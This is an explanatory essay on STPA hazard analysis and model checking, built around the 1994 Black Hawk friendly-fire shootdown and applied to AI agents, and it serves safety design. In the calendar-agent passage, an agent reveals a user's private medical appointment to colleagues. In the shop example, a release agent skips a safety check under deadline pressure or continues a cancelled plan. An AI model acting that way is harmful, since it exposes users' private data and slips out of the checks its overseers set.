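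The fighters and helicopters belonged to an operation that protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. One AWACS controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone and was supposed to hand them off to a second controller when they entered it. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* (Leveson, Allen and Storey, 2002) describes how the helicopters landed at a town just inside the zone and then flew deep into it. The first controller never handed them off. He didn't recognise the code name they gave for their destination, didn't look it up, and thought they were still near the border.

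The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters. The lead pilot detected the helicopters and sent two kinds of electronic identification query. One showed they weren't sending the code for the zone. The other got the right reply for about a second and then nothing, which nobody has fully explained. He flew past, mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", meaning only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation. He then fired without consulting the AWACS officer who had to approve the attack.

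### Habits that no longer fitted together

Several groups had adapted their procedures to suit their own work. The examples below come from Leveson and colleagues and from her later book, *Engineering a Safer World*.

| Local practice | Why it made sense | What it undermined |
|---|---|---|
| The first controller kept the helicopters instead of handing them off | They usually stayed close to the border, so two handoffs probably seemed a waste of effort | The second controller had to know who was in the zone |
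| The helicopters entered before fighters had checked the zone | They made frequent trips to a base just inside it and had an official exception | The F-15 pilots' written orders told them that no allied aircraft would be there yet |
| The helicopter crews stayed on the first controller's radio frequency | Their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment | They couldn't hear the F-15 pilots or talk to them |
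| F-16 squadrons collected the helicopters' schedules, but F-15 squadrons didn't | F-16s often flew low enough to meet helicopters, and F-15s rarely did | The overall commander attended F-16 briefings and assumed that every squadron had the schedules |

In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Army officer Scott Snook explained the shootdown through what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The groups hardly affected one another on most days, so each could adapt the rules without harm. When their work suddenly overlapped, each group expected the others to be following the original rules.

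Bisbey (2014), in *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams*, defines practical drift as unintentional. The definition fits the missing handoff, which apparently nobody decided to end. It fits the helicopters' early entry and radio frequency less well, because senior officers knew about both and allowed them.

Leveson and colleagues agree that practice had moved away from procedure, but they ask why nobody higher up had noticed. They begin with the conditions the operation needs to be safe, such as "fighters must not fire on friendly aircraft". They then examine each level of command to find who should have enforced those conditions and why the enforcement failed.

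The two accounts differ most clearly over the handoff. Snook attributes the failure to a broken computer terminal, which made it harder for the two controllers to communicate. Leveson and colleagues reply that the first controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. Snook also points out that this AWACS crew had never trained as a team. *Engineering a Safer World* disputes that explanation, because experienced controllers and instructors were just as confused about who was responsible for helicopters. It argues that commanders had never set up a handoff procedure for helicopters or checked what the crews were doing instead.

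The control-based explanation seems stronger on this point, because more team training would still have left the crew with no procedure to practise. Similarly, better discipline among the helicopter crews would not have corrected their wrong identification code. For about two years, the Army had been receiving a copy of the daily orders that left out the instruction to change codes inside the zone.

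However, this kind of analysis has the benefit of hindsight. An official familiar with the investigations said they had identified more than 130 mistakes. It is easy afterwards to name a check that would have caught one of them, but harder to find the gap beforehand.

### Asking how each instruction could go wrong

Leveson's method for doing this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Engineering a Safer World* describes hazard analysis as investigating an accident before it occurs. In outline, STPA works like this:

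1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. For each instruction, they ask whether it could cause harm if it is missing, given wrongly, given too early, too late or out of order, or stopped too soon or applied too long.
4. They work out how each of these could happen and write rules to prevent it.

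The third step applies to machines as well as people. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists four failures of an aircraft's automatic brakes: not braking in an emergency landing, braking during the takeoff run, braking too late after the crew abandon a takeoff, and releasing too early during a landing. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a similar checklist that lists acting in the wrong order as a separate item.

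A common cause to look for in the fourth step is a controller with an outdated picture of the situation. The first AWACS controller gave no warning about the helicopters because he believed they were far from the fighters.

In this invented example, two AI agents help an online shop replace a database column of prices called *dollars* with one called *cents*. The database agent adds the new column, fills it in and deletes the old one. The release agent installs version 2 of the shop's software, which reads *cents*, on two servers running version 1, which reads *dollars*. The hazard is that a customer sees no price or the wrong one.

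| What goes wrong | Database agent: convert the prices | Release agent: install version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Version 2 finds no prices | A server stays on version 1 and has no prices once *dollars* is gone |
| Given wrongly | It multiplies by 10 instead of 100, so version 2 charges a tenth of the price | It picks a server connected to a different database, which has no *cents* column |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It deletes *dollars* while version 1 is still running | It installs version 2 before *cents* is ready |
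| Stopped too soon | It crashes with 60% of the prices converted | It crashes after one server, so both versions are running |
| Applied too long | It keeps the table locked, so nobody can place an order | It keeps reinstalling version 2 after someone has cancelled the change |

Three rules cover nearly all of these cases:

1. The database agent keeps both columns, with matching prices, until every server has confirmed that it is running version 2.
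2. Just before each installation, the release agent checks the database which that server uses. It goes ahead only if every price in *cents* is 100 times the price in *dollars*.
3. Every command includes the number of the current plan, and the database and servers refuse commands with an older number.

The first rule makes a half-finished release harmless, because both versions can find their prices. The prices have to match because a shopkeeper might change one through version 1 while customers are already using version 2. The second rule catches a missing, incorrect or incomplete conversion without relying on the database agent's report. The third uses a fencing token to stop an agent that continues with a cancelled plan. None of the rules covers the locked table, which needs a time limit.

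If the release agent stops responding halfway, the shop stays open but the old column may never be removed. This liveness failure does little harm, so alerting a human engineer after a day would probably be enough.

### Trying every order of events

A model checker is a program that can test whether the rules work together. It visits every state that a simplified model of the system can reach, whatever order the events happen in. If it reaches an unsafe state, it prints the steps that led there.

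In the shop, the database agent has three steps (add, fill and delete) and the release agent has two (install on the first server, then on the second). These five steps can happen in ten different orders, and only one is safe, because both installations have to come after the fill step and before the delete step. A few test runs could easily all follow that order and miss the nine unsafe ones. With the first two rules in force, the checker would find that the work can finish only in the safe order. It can also simulate a crash of either agent after any step, and would find that the prices are still readable every time.

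The number of orders in which agents can act grows extremely fast as agents and steps are added. Ten agents with three independent steps each can act in more than 10²⁴ orders. But at any moment each agent has finished zero, one, two or three steps, so the system has only 4¹⁰ possible states, or about a million. Model checkers can cover some large systems because they examine states and don't repeat the work for every order that leads to the same state. Real programs have many more variables, so engineers have to leave a lot out of the model.

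A model checker examines only the deviations included in the model. Suppose the shop has a third server, which is switched off for repair during the change and missing from the list of servers. It comes back after the deletion, still running version 1, and finds no prices. A model with two servers that are always on cannot reveal this failure. Once someone adds a server that goes offline and returns, the checker finds the failure immediately. The fix is to make every restarted server confirm its version before it takes orders. Model checking therefore needs a good list of deviations to start with, and STPA is one way to produce it.

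### A calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods for an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues, even though each tool works correctly.

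The researchers adapted STPA by asking what each person affected by the agent values and turning each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it, while colleagues value prompt notice and could miss a change. This led to two rules for the agent's tools. An email must not include information that should be kept private from its recipient unless the user agrees, and the agent must email each attendee once directly after every change to an event.

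They then modelled the agent in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules. After they added the rules, it found no violations for the given tools, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and tell everyone.

This result applies to a model, and Doshi and colleagues had yet to build the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The result also depends on correct labels, since the agent could still send a private title labelled "public". As written, the second rule has no fallback if the email service fails after the agent has moved the meeting, so the attendees would arrive at the old time. The next version of the model should include this kind of deviation.

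*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that helps with safety analysis. One hazard it found was a report being emailed with unresolved errors. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method for agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent's decision rules aren't written down, so RL-STPA looks for dangerous scenarios by experiment instead of working them out from the control diagram.

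### How STPA compares with older methods

An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), examines how each component of a system could fail and what would follow. It works well for failures like a cracked pipe or a dead sensor, but less well for the shop or the calendar, where every component can work as designed and the result can still be harmful.

Evidence that STPA finds more problems in practice than older methods is mixed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) reports that in several comparisons STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many others, often involving software, though Leveson developed STPA. Sulaman, Beer, Felderer and Höst (2019) compared STPA with FMEA on a system for avoiding frontal car collisions and concluded that the two methods gave similar results, but they looked at only one system and took their STPA results from an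 earlier study. It seems reasonable to use STPA for interactions between agents, but not to assume that it replaces a component-by-component check.

STPA also takes a lot of work, and language models can do some of it. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, a model listed 50 possible unsafe actions, and reviewers rated 39 as correct and useful, 6 as correct but useless and 5 as wrong. These figures don't show how many unsafe actions the model missed, which matters more for safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more likely people are to treat passing it as proof that the system is safe.

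### Why normal operation hides the fault

If nobody finds the missing case by analysis, it can take a long time to show up in daily work. Suppose an airport has 500 landings a day, one go-around per 1,000 landings, and a conflicting takeoff during 10% of go-arounds (the traffic figures are invented). The expected number of conflicts per day is:

500 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.05

That is one conflict every 20 days. If conflicts happen at random, about 70% of weeks have none. A controller who works a fifth of the airport's hours would handle one roughly every 100 days and could easily put it down to bad luck.

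A long record without conflicts is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each deviation independently leads to a conflict with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* deviations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). After 3,000 go-arounds without a conflict, one can say with 95% confidence only that the conflict rate is below about 0.1% per go-around. This airport has one go-around every two days, so reaching 3,000 would take more than 16 years.

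Evidence that the rules stay safe when an agent deviates has to be counted in deviations, because routine operation produces few of them. Three thousand landings without an accident, for example, would include only about three go-arounds. Deliberate fault injection can produce thousands of deviations in a day, although repeating one scripted fault 3,000 times doesn't give 3,000 independent tests.

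The operation over Iraq had gone more than three years without an accident before the shootdown. By the same rule, three accident-free years are compatible with a rate of up to one accident a year. That limit assumes constant risk, but a flight deep into the zone was riskier than the usual short trips to the border. Leveson and colleagues argue that people's local adaptations had made up for poor coordination, and so hid it until the day those adaptations failed.

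### Learning from near misses

Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they can reveal a fault sooner. If one in 100 conflicts at the invented airport ended in a collision, there would be a conflict every 20 days but a collision only about every five and a half years.

Information about a near miss has to reach the people who need it. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, is meant to spread such warnings more widely. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for an unintentional violation if they report it within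 ten days.

Voluntary reports can reveal a problem, but they can't show how common it is, because many people don't report. Automatic records are better for counting. After the collision near Washington National airport in January 2025, the NTSB found 85 earlier events in a little over three years in which a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. The data existed before the accident, but nobody had used them to move the helicopter route.

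*Engineering a Safer World* reports that the Black Hawk pilots complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The Black Hawk pilots got new radios only after the shootdown six months later. The operation had also held a safety meeting the week before the shootdown because there had been so many close calls involving F-15s. A reporting system therefore needs a named person who must answer each report and has the authority to change the rule or stop the operation.

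AI agents could produce such records automatically. In the shop, every refused command and every failed price check is a near miss. If refusals rise from one a week to ten, the agents are acting on outdated information about the plan more often, and an engineer should find out why before a bad command is carried out.

### Repairs that cause trouble

The commander testified that officers had presented the helicopters' radio frequency to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters' radios couldn't follow the fighters' anti-jamming signals. The frequency let the helicopter crews talk to the first controller but cut them off from the F-15s. The fighter pilots had orders to turn off the anti-jamming mode when talking to certain types of aircraft, but the Black Hawk was missing from the list. Either measure might have worked if someone had checked it against the other.

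The AWACS crew made a similar mistake on the day. When they lost radar contact with the helicopters, they removed the helicopter symbol from the screen so that commanders on the ground wouldn't see a false position. This also removed the reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone. A symbol marked "last known position" would have been accurate and kept that reminder on the screen.

After the shootdown, AWACS controllers had to regularly broadcast the positions of friendly helicopters to all aircraft. This is a stronger fix than better training in recognising helicopters, because it can warn a fighter pilot even when a handoff, a schedule or an identification code has failed. But it takes up radio time, and it works only if the controllers know where the helicopters are. They often lost contact in the mountains, so they also need a fallback for when a helicopter disappears from radar.

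People also work around repairs that get in their way. Doshi and colleagues would ask users for confirmation only when an action could cause a real loss, because users who have to confirm too many actions get used to the prompts and stop paying attention. If the shop's price check takes 20 minutes and delays urgent fixes, an engineer may add an option to skip it, and the release agent may start using that option whenever there is a deadline. Logging every skipped check would show this early. If agents skip the check every week, making it faster will probably help more than repeating the instruction to run it.

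*Engineering a Safer World* recommends recording the assumptions behind each safety rule and checking them before anything changes. The shop's first rule depends on the database agent having a complete list of servers. Following the recommendation, anyone adding a server would first have to put it on that list and run the model checker again.
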